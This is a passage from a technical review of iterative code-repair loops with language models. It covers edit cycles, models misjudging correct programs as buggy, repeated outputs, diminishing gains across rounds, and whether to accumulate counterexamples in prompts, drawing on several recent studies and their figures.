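In one example, Gemini reviewed a program that finds the next year with the same calendar. It reported that a `break` statement was in the wrong place, then replaced the surrounding lines with identical ones. With deterministic decoding and no history, such a failure is permanent because the next round sends the same prompt and produces the same edit. A loop that stops when the program is unchanged would therefore end after a failed edit as if the model had approved the program.

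Search-and-replace edits led to many more cycles than whole-file edits. The cycles were also longer and took more rounds to reach. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that whole-file editing lets the model keep the program's logic consistent, whereas a single search-and-replace edit may need another to compensate for it. They also suggest that the model may have one preferred way of writing each program. It can produce that version when it rewrites the whole file, but when it edits piece by piece, it may mistake correct code for a bug because the code differs from that version. They tested neither explanation, and the difference in reasoning between the two formats could also contribute.

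In one cycle of length two, Gemini's explanations contradicted its edits. The program computed the length of part of a text as `l - k + 1`. Gemini explained that the length should be `l - k + 1`, then replaced it with `l - k`. In the next round, it explained what was wrong with `l - k + 1`, which was no longer in the program, and then restored it.

Some cycles contain only correct programs, so the model keeps changing the code without affecting any test result. Others contain only incorrect ones. If a cycle alternates between one correct and one incorrect program, whether the user gets a working program depends on whether the limit on rounds is odd or even.

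Cycles also occur when models rewrite text or code for reasons other than repair. *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) cites earlier work in which repeated paraphrasing often settled into a cycle of two versions, and a study of repeated refactoring in which some prompts made the code alternate between a few variants.

### False belief that a bug remains

A model that edits a correct program has usually misclassified it as buggy. Wang-Lin and colleagues looked for this classification in the activations of Qwen2.5-7B. They asked the model whether each program contained a bug and kept the programs for which it gave "yes" or "no" a probability above 90%. They then averaged the activations over each group and subtracted one average from the other. From about layer 19, the resulting direction in activation space almost perfectly separated the programs the model classified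 as buggy from those it classified as correct. The direction did not align with the difference between the output tokens for "yes" and "no", so it probably encoded more than the answer the model was about to give.

Wang-Lin and colleagues then added multiples of this direction to the activations during repair. Pushing the model towards "no bug" stopped it from editing, so every correct program stayed correct and no incorrect program was repaired. Pushing it towards "bug" produced only slightly more rounds of editing, because the model began to search for lines that were not in the program, which ended the runs. With a stronger push, the model's output described a program that prints "Hello, World!" as correct and also as containing a bug. The direction controls how readily the model edits but does not help it identify which programs need editing. This is expected because the direction comes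 from the model's own verdicts, not from test results.

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models did not reliably recognise correct answers when they decided for themselves whether to keep correcting. Over several rounds they turned correct answers into wrong ones, so self-correction made the results worse overall.

### Narrow output distribution

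Models also repeat themselves when they have no current program to judge, so a false belief about the current program can't explain every repetition. In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026), Qwen2.5-Coder-32B received the same prompt repeatedly until it produced a correct solution or ran out of time. The prompt contained no earlier attempts, counterexamples or signs of failure, so each response was an independent draw from the same distribution, at a temperature of 0.8.

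The model gave 16,824 responses to 171 tasks that asked for missing parts of distributed protocols. Egolf and colleagues counted the distinct responses to each task and found 7,326 in total, so more than half were repeats. The model did better on 42 tasks about recursive functions, solving 39 of them in at most six attempts each. On the three it failed, it produced 48 distinct solutions in 179 attempts, 7 in 414, and 2 in 516.

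After 516 failures, further sampling from the same prompt is unlikely to help. If each attempt had even a 1% chance of being correct, the chance of 516 straight failures would be only about 0.6%. The symbolic tool for the same tasks, which enumerates candidates systematically, tried 4,795 candidates on the one task it failed.

These repeats occur because the model gives most of its probability to a few answers. They are not cycles of a map, because no response affects the next one. A repair loop can also repeat answers if its feedback shifts that probability too little. Egolf and colleagues ran GPT-5 only once per task, so their experiment doesn't show whether a stronger model would repeat itself as often.

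### Returning to the same location

A model can also get stuck when it is given a failing test. Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026), in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, tested GPT-5.3 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-Coder, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 on 538 buggy Python programs. In one experiment, the models had up to five further rounds to repair the programs they had failed to fix at first. Each prompt contained the problem, the current program and failing test results. Jaiswal and colleagues write that after the first rounds the models return to the same places in the code and make similar changes. They don't report how often this happened, and their only evidence for it is the examples in their appendix, all from Qwen3-Coder.

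One program counts the routes down a ski slope. The failing test showed that the first answer should be 8 but was 19. Qwen3-Coder returned identical code in all five rounds, and all 100 tests failed each time. Because the program did not change, neither did the feedback, so a narrow output distribution would be enough to keep the model repeating the same code. Another program, which traces a path through a grid, initially passed 30 of its 99 tests. The model kept returning to step sizes and boundaries, and by the third round all 30 of those tests were failing.

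A third example shows the risk of stopping a repair loop too soon. The program adds letters to the front or back of a string, and three successive versions each passed 68 of 114 tests. The model had changed how the program stored the string but had not fixed the mistake, which was two swapped branches. In the next round it switched them back, and the program passed every test.

Jaiswal and colleagues mainly studied what happens when the prompt contains a wrong diagnosis. They gave each model a correct explanation of the bug and, separately, one that confidently placed the bug in the wrong part of the code. Depending on the model, between 68 and 187 of the 538 programs passed with the correct explanation but failed with the wrong one. The reverse happened for only 9 to 34. When asked separately, the models usually recognised that the wrong explanation was wrong.

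Wrong feedback alone can also create a cycle. In a follow-up experiment, GPT-5.1 Codex wrote a new misleading instruction each round, with only the current code as input. In one run, it wrote an instruction for Qwen3-Coder to move a calculation into a function, then two rounds later wrote one to move the calculation back out. Qwen3-Coder made both changes.

Jaiswal and colleagues then removed the misleading instructions and found that most of the damaged programs did not recover within five rounds. They attribute this to the damaged starting code, but the model had already failed on these programs for several rounds, so the programs may have been harder to repair from any starting point.

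A few extra measurements can help separate the causes. If the same wrong program keeps appearing when the model starts afresh from the task description, its output distribution is probably too narrow. If the model reports a bug in a program that is known to be correct, it has misjudged the program. If the programs differ but the edits keep changing the same lines while the same test fails, the model has probably misidentified where the bug is. A single loop can have more than one of these problems.

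### What blind loops say about loops with a verifier

The damage that Wang-Lin and colleagues measured came from edits to correct programs. A loop with good tests would not make these edits because it would already have stopped, so it can't enter a cycle that contains a correct program. It can still cycle among incorrect programs or get stuck at an incorrect fixed point, as the ski-slope example shows.

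The repair rates from the blind experiment are also a poor guide to loops with a verifier. The 17% rate comes from small models that were neither told what the program should do nor shown an input on which it fails. A model given both should have a higher repair rate. The blind results are more relevant to automated code review without tests, where the model itself decides whether anything is left to fix.

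The damage rate also cannot be used to estimate how often individual tests regress while a program is still being repaired, because Wang-Lin and colleagues classified each program only as correct or incorrect. They recorded no damage when an edit took a program from one failed test to ten.

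## Why gains shrink after the first rounds

Most repair loops fix many programs in the first round and very few after the third or fourth. There are three likely reasons. The loop may solve the easy tasks early, leaving only hard ones. The model may start repeating itself, or new regressions may cancel out new fixes. Each would need a different remedy, but the usual graph of the share of tasks solved by each round can look the same in all three cases.

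### Repair compared with fresh attempts

A model with a test suite can repair a failing program, or it can write new programs from the task description until one passes. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches. The paper tested Code Llama 13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now old, on HumanEval and on 300 tasks from APPS, a collection of interview and competition problems. Each model wrote one or more programs for a task. If they all failed, the model used the error messages to explain each bug and write repaired versions. As a baseline, the same model wrote the same total number of programs from scratch.

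Gains from repair were often modest and sometimes absent. When GPT-4 wrote ten programs for each APPS task and repaired each one once, its pass rate was 1.05 times the rate for 20 fresh programs. When it wrote two programs and repaired each ten times, its pass rate was 0.97 times the rate for 22 fresh programs. Starting with a varied set of programs helped more than repairing the same program many times.

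In experiments by Olausson and colleagues, weak feedback was the main limit on repair. On HumanEval, 9.1% of Code Llama's repairs passed when it explained its own bugs, and 39.3% passed when GPT-4 explained them. The researchers also asked 16 people to explain the bugs in 40 failing GPT-4 programs. GPT-4's repairs passed 33.3% of the time with its own explanations and 52.6% with the human ones. The researchers judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations to be clearly wrong, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones. The participants could see two of GPT-4's explanations while writing theirs, so the experiment didn't test people working alone.

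*How Many Tries Does It Take?* repeated the comparison between repair and fresh samples with newer models on HumanEval, allowing five attempts for each method. Llama 3.1 8B did better with fresh samples (79.9% against 76.8%), Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout did better with repair by two to four points, and Qwen3 32B solved 92.7% both ways. Repair also used 11% to 54% fewer tokens, but the token comparison is biased towards repair because the repair loop stopped at the first passing program, while the resampling run drew five samples for every problem. Qwen3 solves about 88% of the problems on its first attempt, so a resampling loop that stopped at the first pass would have saved most of those tokens too.

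### Repair rates by round

The main experiment in *How Many Tries Does It Take?* tested seven models on HumanEval and 257 problems from MBPP, another set of short Python tasks. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 32B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three others from the Llama 3 and 4 families, two with at least 17 billion active parameters and one with 70 billion. After a failure, the model received the problem, its last program and the error message, for up to four rounds at temperature 0.

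Every model improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and 16.0 to 30.0 on MBPP. The first two rounds produced between 76% and 95% of each gain. Some of the drop in later rounds is unavoidable because fewer failing programs remain to be fixed. The repair rate among programs that still fail accounts for this. The table adds up the results of all seven models, with the MBPP counts calculated from the published percentages.

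| Round | HumanEval: fixed | Repair rate | MBPP: fixed | Repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 of 229 | 34% | 278 of 612 | 45% |
| 2 | 21 of 151 | 14% | 64 of 334 | 19% |
| 3 | 16 of 130 | 12% | 36 of 270 | 13% |
| 4 | 4 of 114 | 4% | 9 of 234 | 4% |

If every round had fixed 34% of the remaining HumanEval programs, as the first did, the four rounds would have fixed about 78, 51, 34 and 22 programs. The actual numbers fell much faster, so having fewer programs left to fix can't explain the whole decline.

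Repair rates depend on the kind of error. On HumanEval, the models eventually repaired about 77% of name errors, where the program uses something it never defined, and 66% of syntax errors. They repaired only about 45% of assertion errors, where the program runs but gives the wrong answer. Assertion errors are harder to repair because the model has to work out which part of its logic failed, while the message for a name error includes the missing name.

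Small differences between these curves mean little. Llama 3.3 70B reached 90.9% after two rounds in the main experiment but 87.8% in a repeat run with the same prompt, even though both runs used temperature 0. The study attributes such differences to the service that hosted the model.

### Ten rounds with different tools

*Is Three the Magic Number?* tested five systems, one of them in two versions, for up to ten rounds. Every system ran once with each of three models, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and GPT-4o mini. The table shows how much the number of completed tasks grew in each of the first five rounds, relative to the round before and averaged over the three models.

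| System and task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model calls, writing tests | 266.7% | 92.2% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 5.9% |
| INTERVENOR, writing code | 6.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| CASCADE, writing tests | 14.3% | 3.1% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, writing code | 4.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter without tests in the first prompt | 871.4% | 11.0% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
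| LDB, translating code | 31.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The study concludes that the first three or four rounds provide most of the achievable gain. This is a reasonable guide to how many rounds to budget for these systems, but measuring gains as relative growth exaggerates the decline. Suppose a loop starts with 20% of tasks complete and fixes half of the remaining tasks in every round. It reaches 60%, 80%, 90% and 95%, so its relative gains fall from 200% to 33%, 12.5% and 5.6% even though the repair rate stays the same.

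The two versions of OpenCodeInterpreter show another reason for a large first gain. When the first prompt omitted the tests, the model did not learn what they required until the first round of feedback, and the number of completed tasks then rose almost tenfold. When the first prompt included the tests, the number rose by 4.6%. Much of the difference therefore comes from giving the model missing information, which it needs only once.

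The study also argues that the design of the system affects the curve more than the choice of model. The curves for different models do have similar shapes within each system. But each system ran on only one dataset, so the shape could come from the system's design or from the tasks.

### Models that kept improving

When gains level off also depends on the model. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, Zhang and Kothari (2026) selected the 32 LeetCode problems that four models had failed most often on a single attempt. The models then had up to ten attempts in Python and in Java, with all their earlier programs and feedback in the prompt. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering, kept solving more problems over many attempts, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 mini often levelled off after one or two.

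The reasoning models improved their programs more often after a wrong answer. Their next program passed more tests in 56% of cases, compared with 27% for the other two models. They had little advantage when a program was too slow, at 23% against 18%. These percentages combine both languages. The gap for wrong answers is partly due to how failures are counted. An unsolved problem adds a failure on every attempt, so the models that solved fewer problems have more failures from the hardest problems in their totals.

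The sampling settings could also have contributed. Zhang and Kothari restricted sampling to the most likely next tokens, using a setting tuned on DeepSeek-R1 for every model except o4-mini, which doesn't allow the change. A narrow setting could make a model without a long reasoning stage repeat itself more. They also didn't include a comparison with ten fresh attempts. Models will sometimes solve a problem on a second try without any feedback, even when the problem was selected because they failed it once.

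The decline also appears in newer models. *Asuka-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build 50 web applications from vague requests, tested each site in a browser and returned feedback in plain language. GPT-5.4, running in the OpenHands agent framework, completed 56.6% of the weighted tasks with its first version, 82.1% after one round of feedback and 90.1% after two.

Repair rates for four other models fell less evenly. GLM-5 fixed 61.8% of failed tasks in the first round of feedback and 44.7% in the second, while MiniMax-M2.7 went from 57.7% to 35.4% and Qwen3.5-Plus from 44.4% to 31.4%. Seed-2.0-Pro barely changed, from 35.7% to 35.4%. The benchmark skips a task until the features it depends on mostly work, so a successful repair can also add new tasks to the pool of failing ones.

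### Easy tasks leave the pool

A repair rate can fall even if no program becomes harder to fix. Suppose 100 programs fail at first, of which 50 are easy to fix and 50 are hard. In every round, the model has a 60% chance of fixing each easy program and a 2% chance of fixing each hard one. The table gives the expected results.

| Round | Still failing before the round | Easy tasks fixed | Hard tasks fixed | Total fixed | Repair rate |
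|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 1 | 31 | 31% |
| 2 | 69 | 12 | 1 | 13 | 19% |
| 3 | 56 | 4.8 | 1 | 5.8 | 10% |
| 4 | 50.3 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 6% |

By the fourth round, almost all the remaining tasks are hard, so the repair rate has fallen from 31% to 6% even though the model is as good at fixing each task as it was at the start. This decline is close to the one in the HumanEval results.

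Gains also shrink when tasks span a continuous range of difficulty, as real tasks do, rather than falling neatly into two groups. If a model has probability p of solving a task on each independent attempt, the chance that the task is still unsolved after k attempts is (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected fraction of tasks still unsolved is 1/(k + 1). Half the tasks remain after one attempt, a third after two and a quarter after three. The success rate on the remaining tasks therefore falls from 1/2 on the first attempt to 1/3 on the second and 1/4 on the third.

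*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves a more general result for repeated sampling. Let P(k) be the average chance of solving a task within k attempts, and let p be a task's chance of being solved in one attempt. Then −log P(k), which is close to the unsolved share once most tasks are solved, shrinks in proportion to k⁻ᵇ exactly when the density of tasks near p = 0 behaves like pᵇ⁻¹. The evenly spread example has b = 1. Gains from later attempts therefore depend on how many tasks the model almost never solves. The theorem assumes independent attempts, so it applies only loosely to a repair loop, in which each attempt starts from the last.

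Olausson and colleagues observed such a spread directly when they sampled 25 repairs for each of the 80 GPT-4 explanations in their human study. No repair passed for 41 of the explanations, at least 23 of the 25 passed for another 23 explanations, and the remaining 16 fell in between. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026) found a similar split when GPT-4o had up to four attempts at each task. GPT-4o finished 83% of tasks in one or two attempts and used all four on 16%, so about 1% took three.

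But some programs have a low repair rate partly because the model misdiagnoses the bug, and a loop that found a better diagnosis could still fix them. For four of the 40 programs in the human study, one GPT-4 explanation led to at least 24 passing repairs and the other led to none. For 16 programs, neither GPT-4 explanation led to any passing repairs, but human explanations led to at least one for seven of these.

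### The model repeats itself

If a model keeps returning the same program or making the same kind of change, as in the stuck loops described earlier, extra rounds add little. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* used temperature 0 and showed the model only its latest program and error, so once the model returned a program unchanged, it should have kept returning it. The study does not report how many of the 110 HumanEval failures remaining at the end were stuck this way.

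*Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026) provides better evidence that repetition reduces later gains. Its system, e-Otter, writes tests that reproduce reported bugs, and each new attempt includes a summary of the changes from earlier attempts.

| Version of e-Otter | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the first execution feedback | 85 tasks solved | 84 tasks solved |
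| Continues without the summary | 88 | 90 |
| Continues with the summary | 100 | 99 |

Continuing past the first feedback solved 15 more tasks with each model when the summary was included, but only three more with Claude and six more with GPT-5.2 when it was not. The tasks were the same, so difficulty alone cannot explain the smaller gains without the summary. The counts are small, but the difference is in the same direction for both models.

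Keeping a full history does not always prevent repetition. In one of Zhang and Kothari's examples, DeepSeek-R1 wrote ten programs for a problem about paths in a tree, and all ten exceeded the time limit. The first program restored its saved state with a loop that could take n steps at each of n nodes. The sixth used a list of removed values instead, but going through that list could take just as long, so the running time still grew with the square of n. A check for identical programs would not catch this kind of repetition because the code was different.

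Sometimes the feedback lacks a fact that the model needs. In *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, 27 of the 69 failures that Qwen 7B could not repair involved properties that the model had made up. The error message showed that the name was invalid but did not include the correct one. A model that hasn't learned the correct name can only guess again in each further round.

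### Regressions cancel fixes

A curve of passing checks flattens when each round breaks about as many checks as it fixes. If the curve counts solved tasks instead, and the loop stops once a version passes every check, a regression can't undo a solved task. It can still keep an unsolved task from being solved, because a single version has to pass all the checks.

Agyekum and Santos report a pattern that fits this explanation. In their Terraform runs, the average gain from the third round to the fourth was below half a percentage point, or about 0.15 of a check per version. The average had almost stopped rising by then, but 20.8% of transitions in the fifth round still lost at least one check under the inclusive count. How much of the flattening these losses explain depends on how many checks the same rounds fixed.

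DeepSeek-R1 also lost a gain on the tree problem. Its first four programs passed 99.56% of the tests, the fifth passed 99.85%, and the next five passed 99.56% again. Zhang and Kothari count an error as fixed whenever the next program passes more tests, so they count the fifth program as a fix and do not subtract the loss that followed. They acknowledge that their metrics do not capture regressions.

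A repair can increase failures at a later check without causing a regression, because a file that fails an early check may never reach the later ones. When GPT-4o repaired infrastructure code, the number of files that failed basic validation fell from 27 to 8, and the number that failed at the planning stage, which works out what the cloud provider would have to change, fell from 19 to 7. The number that failed security policy checks rose from 9 to 14. Some repairs may have broken a policy that the file had met before, but some of the new failures could be old problems that the repair exposed.

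### Telling the explanations apart

A cumulative solve curve shows how many tasks had a passing program by each round. This is enough to choose how many rounds to allow for the same model, prompt and kind of task. The curve cannot fall, so it can't reveal regressions by itself. The same is true of the best-so-far scores described earlier and the curves that Chen, Xu and colleagues plot.

Wang and colleagues extended their test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 to eight rounds, and its cumulative scores rose steadily to 100%. They take this as evidence that the feedback introduced no regressions. To show that, they would have to rerun every passed task on each new version and stop counting any that now fail. The result does show that the tasks were solvable, so the flattening after two rounds was not a permanent limit.

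The curve also doesn't show whether the pool of tasks changed or the model did. In the worked example, the repair rate falls from 31% to 19% to 10% because the easy tasks are fixed and leave the pool. If all 100 tasks were equally difficult and the model's chance of fixing each one fell in the same way, perhaps because it was repeating itself, the expected curve would be identical.

A single run per task can't settle the question either. A task still failing in round four has failed in the first three, whatever its chance of repair. Even a task with a 40% chance of repair in each round would fail three times in a row about 22% of the time.

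We still need to measure the repair rate for the same task in different rounds. A researcher could save the failing program and full prompt from every round, then sample perhaps 25 repairs from each, as Olausson and colleagues did for a single round. If each task's rate stays steady while the average over the remaining tasks falls, the average is falling because easier tasks are being solved and dropping out. If the rate for the same task falls, the loop is getting worse at repairing it. For the HumanEval runs above, this would require 15,600 repairs, 25 for each of 624 saved programs.

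Running the full test suite on every repair would help distinguish repetition from regression. Repairs that keep failing the same tests with the same wrong outputs suggest repetition, while repairs that fix the reported failure but break other tests show regression. Newly passing and newly failing tests need separate counts, because the net change can be zero in both cases.

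## Putting all earlier counterexamples in the prompt

Accumulation puts every counterexample found so far into each round's prompt. It is the simplest way to discourage a model from undoing its fix for the input 1900 when it repairs the code for 2000. Unlike a CEGIS solver, a language model can still write a program that fails on some of the listed counterexamples.

Few studies isolate the effect of accumulating counterexamples in the prompt. Most choose some form of memory and report only how well the whole system works.

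### What existing loops keep

Some loops show the model only current failures. *LLMLOOP* (Ravi, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool for Java programs. Once a program compiles, the tool runs the given tests and returns those that fail, each with a stack trace (the chain of function calls that led to the error). A test that the program now passes therefore drops out of the feedback until it fails again.

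With GPT-4o mini on 164 problems, 71.7% of programs were correct at first, 76.4% after the model had fixed compilation errors and 79.5% after feedback from the given tests. Later stages, including static analysis and automatically generated tests, raised the figure to 80.9%. Like other pass rates, these figures don't measure regressions. The tool raises the temperature by 0.1 when errors persist, which can stop the model from repeating the same program and requires no memory of earlier rounds.

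Egolf and colleagues kept even less from earlier attempts because they never changed the prompt. On the recursive-function tasks, a counterexample generator disproved 501 of Qwen2.5-Coder's answers, but the counterexamples had no effect on the model's next attempt.

Polgreen and colleagues used a limited window of counterexamples for their small neural network, which falls between these designs and full accumulation. They don't report results for different limits, so it isn't clear whether keeping the discarded counterexamples would have helped or harmed the system.

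Researchers have accumulated counterexamples in language models' prompts since at least 2023, when Jha and colleagues did so with GPT-4 and older models. The models had to plan moves that would rearrange stacked blocks. After each failure, the verifier added to the prompt either the whole incorrect plan or an opening sequence that no correct plan could start with. In one example, the fifth step of a twelve-step plan was to pick up block 2 from the table, but block 2 was on top of block 3. The verifier ruled out every plan that began with the same five steps, and the next plan was correct. Jha and colleagues expected longer context windows to allow more rounds by making room for more counterexamples. They did not compare a prompt containing all earlier failures with one containing only the latest.

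In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) add one new counterexample per round to a prompt that also contains every earlier program and the failure that ruled it out. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote heuristics for ten planning problems, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. A heuristic estimates how far a state is from the goal, and the planner always moves to a state with a lower estimate. A counterexample is usually a state from which no move lowers the estimate, so the planner gets stuck.

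Pereira and colleagues' verifier checks the training tasks in a fixed order and stops at the first failure. In their example prompt, the first four candidates passed 5, 16, 17 and 73 tasks before failing one. The verifier starts from the first task every time, so it found no regressions on tasks that earlier candidates had passed. This is a single run, and the verifier can't detect regressions on tasks after the first failure.

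The average run needed only 3.4 candidates, so the prompt rarely had to hold more than a few earlier failures. When Pereira and colleagues replaced the counterexamples with a report of how far the planner had got, the number of test tasks solved by the same simple planner fell from 623 to 412 out of 900. They changed what each failure report contained but did not run the loop without its history, so the comparison doesn't show how many reports the prompt should keep.

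| Loop | Counterexamples the model receives | Earlier attempts the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Egolf and colleagues | none | none |
| Ravi and colleagues | tests that fail now | none described |
| Polgreen and colleagues | recent ones, up to a limit | none |
| Jha and colleagues | all | all rejected plans, or their faulty openings |
| Pereira and colleagues | all | all |

A direct test would run the same model on the same tasks with two prompts, one with only the newest counterexample and one with all of them, and count how often the repaired code fails an earlier counterexample again. No such comparison appears to have been published. A careful test would also need a third prompt, as long as the one with all the counterexamples but filled with examples that no candidate had failed. A longer list gives the model more information about the task, and the third prompt would show how much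 of any improvement comes from that information rather than from protecting earlier fixes.

### Learning regular expressions from counterexamples

The most detailed evidence on accumulating counterexamples comes from *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (Liu, Sala and colleagues, 2026). The model sees strings labelled as inside or outside a set and has to find a regular expression, which is a pattern that strings can match, that describes the set exactly. In the notation of the paper's simpler dataset, `(a b + a c)*` describes any sequence of "ab" and "ac" blocks, including an empty one. The model gets no description of the set in words, so it can't rely on a remembered rule as it could with leap years.

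The simple dataset uses three letters and three operations: joining patterns, choosing between them and repeating them. The extended dataset uses 63 characters and adds operations such as negation and counted repetition. Liu and colleagues measured difficulty mainly by depth, the number of repetitions nested inside one another. Their main model was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, run at temperature 0.

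The verifier, called the teacher, has access to the target expression. It converts the target and the model's candidate into finite automata, simple machines that read a string one character at a time and accept or reject it. From these it computes every string on which the two disagree, so it can't miss a wrong candidate the way a test suite can. If there are no such strings, the candidate is correct and the run ends. Otherwise the teacher returns a varied sample of strings that the candidate wrongly accepts or rejects.

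The loop adds each counterexample to a list that stays in the prompt. A run starts with at most eight labelled strings. After the first candidate, it allows 11 more rounds, each of which can add up to 250 counterexamples, so the list could grow to 2,758 entries.

Many of those entries would be near duplicates, so the teacher groups them into clusters. If several characters have the same effect at some point in a string, the teacher writes them as one class. The entry `S[0-9]#run` stands for ten strings, from `S0#run` to `S9#run`, and a candidate has to classify all ten correctly. In the leap-year example, a cluster would replace 1900, 2100 and 2200 with "any century year not divisible by 400". A model that receives this cluster can't satisfy it with the rule "divisible by 4, except 1900".

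The full system also uses *reflection*. The prompt includes the previous candidate, the model's short explanation of it, the new counterexamples, and an instruction to work out what went wrong before answering. The outer loop therefore keeps every counterexample but only the latest attempt.

Liu and colleagues compared three versions. The baseline received up to 3,000 random labelled strings. The second received clustered counterexamples and gave one answer per round. The third added reflection and an inner loop that checks each answer against the stored examples. Every version solved all the expressions at depth 0. The table gives success rates for most other depths, with three runs per expression.

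| Dataset and depth | Random examples | Counterexamples | Counterexamples, reflection and inner loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, depth 1 | 50.8% | 92.1% | 100.0% |
| Simple, depth 3 | 27.0% | 61.9% | 77.8% |
| Simple, depth 4 | 3.2% | 23.8% | 38.1% |
| Extended, depth 1 | 66.7% | 77.8% | 84.1% |
| Extended, depth 2 | 38.9% | 68.5% | 74.1% |

Counterexamples made a large difference, and at most depths above 0 the one-answer version also used fewer tokens than the baseline. The baseline could receive more strings than the other versions, but its strings were less useful because the candidate often already classifies a random string correctly. In all three versions the model received a growing set of examples, so the results show what to put in the list, but not whether old entries need to stay there.

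Clustering by itself had a large effect. Liu and colleagues ran the full system once on each of 21 simple expressions at every depth. Replacing individual strings with clusters raised the number solved from 19 to 21 at depth 1, from 10 to 18 at depth 2 and from 11 to 16 at depth 3. Part of this gain may be hard to reproduce in ordinary program repair. The teacher can form a cluster because it has access to the target and can prove that a class of strings shares the same fault. A failing unit test supplies only one input, and generalising from it requires guessing which other inputs should behave the same way.

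### Why a complete list is not enough

Liu and colleagues found that models sometimes returned expressions that did not fit the examples in the prompt. They don't report how often this happened, but a simple calculation shows why it could be common even for an accurate model.

Suppose the list has 20 examples and a new candidate has a 95% chance of satisfying each one. If these chances are independent, the candidate has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of satisfying all 20. Raising that to 90% would require a chance of about 99.5% on each example. With a 99% chance on each, the candidate would satisfy every example in a list of 20 about 82% of the time, but only 37% of the time in a list of 100. The list grows with every failed round, so if the chance of satisfying each example stays the same, the model becomes less likely to satisfy them all.

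Real examples are seldom independent. If all 20 examples are century years such as 1900, a single clause may determine whether they all pass, and the chance of satisfying the whole list is then close to 95%. At the other extreme, each candidate might fix 19 examples and break a different one each time, so that no candidate satisfies the list. Both cases are consistent with a 95% pass rate on each example, so the chance of satisfying the whole list can be anywhere from 0% to 95%.

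The calculation also suggests why clusters might help. Twenty strings that test the same rule amount to one requirement, but the model has to infer this. If the prompt states the rule as one entry, the model has fewer separate requirements to meet.

### Checking each answer against the list

Liu and colleagues added the inner loop because models did not reliably follow the list. After each answer, a program outside the model checks that the expression is valid and tests it on every stored example. If either check fails, the model receives the syntax error or the misclassified examples and tries again, with up to three tries per round. In the calculation above, three independent tries would give a 74% chance that at least one candidate satisfies all 20 examples, up from 36% with a single try.

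The inner loop does not guarantee such a candidate. It gives each try a score, half for being valid and half for the share of stored examples it classifies correctly:

score = ½ × (1 if valid, otherwise 0) + ½ × (1 − misclassified examples / stored examples).

A valid expression that fails 2 of 40 stored examples scores 0.975. If no try scores higher, the loop passes this expression to the next round even though it fails counterexamples the model has already seen. A strict acceptance check would reject it.

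Liu and colleagues removed the parts in turn to measure what each contributed. The table shows how many of 21 simple expressions each version solved, with one run per expression. All versions except the baseline used clustered counterexamples.

| Version | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 11 | 3 | 4 |
| Counterexamples only | 18 | 15 | 13 |
| Reflection, no inner loop | 18 | 14 | 14 |
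| Inner loop, no reflection | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| Reflection and inner loop | 21 | 18 | 16 |

Removing the inner loop lowered success from 100.0% to 85.7%, from 85.7% to 66.7%, and from 76.2% to 66.7%, or by 3, 4 and 2 of the 21 expressions. Reflection made almost no difference unless the inner loop was present.

The extended dataset gives weaker support. Removing the inner loop reduced the number of expressions solved at depth 1 from 17 to 16 of 21 and left the success rate at depth 2 unchanged at 77.8%. (The published percentages at depth 2 fit 18 expressions, not the 21 that the paper gives.) Removing reflection improved the results at both depths.

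Differences of this size could also be partly due to chance. At depth 2 of the extended dataset, the counterexamples-only version solved 68.5% of runs in the main experiment, which had three runs per expression, but 55.6% in the ablation, which had one run per expression. The settings appear to be the same, and the gap is equivalent to more than two of the 18 expressions.

### Extra tokens as a rival explanation

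The inner loop gives the model more attempts and more time to reason, so its benefit might be unrelated to the stored examples. The system also compares each try with the target expression, so with three tries per round it can test up to 36 candidates, compared with 12 without the inner loop.

Liu and colleagues tested part of this explanation with a version that proposed ten expressions in each round and kept the one with the best score. It solved 17, 13 and 13 expressions at depths 1, 2 and 3, compared with 18, 15 and 13 for the version with counterexamples only. Proposing more candidates didn't help by itself, which is evidence against the idea that the inner loop works only by giving the model more chances.

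The test doesn't rule out the effect of extra reasoning, because the model wrote all ten expressions in a single response, whereas in the inner loop it can reason at length before each try. In the same paper, Liu and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 at medium and highest reasoning effort, and the result suggests that reasoning matters a great deal.

| GPT-5.4 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
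| Medium effort, random examples | 38.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Medium effort, full system | 90.5% | 47.6% | 57.1% |
| Highest effort, random examples | 90.5% | 71.4% | 75.0% |
| Highest effort, full system | 100.0% | 95.2% | 85.7% |

At the highest reasoning effort, the model with random examples matched the full system at medium effort at depth 1 and did much better than it at depths 2 and 3. Counterexamples still helped at the highest effort, but more reasoning alone can improve results more than the inner loop does.

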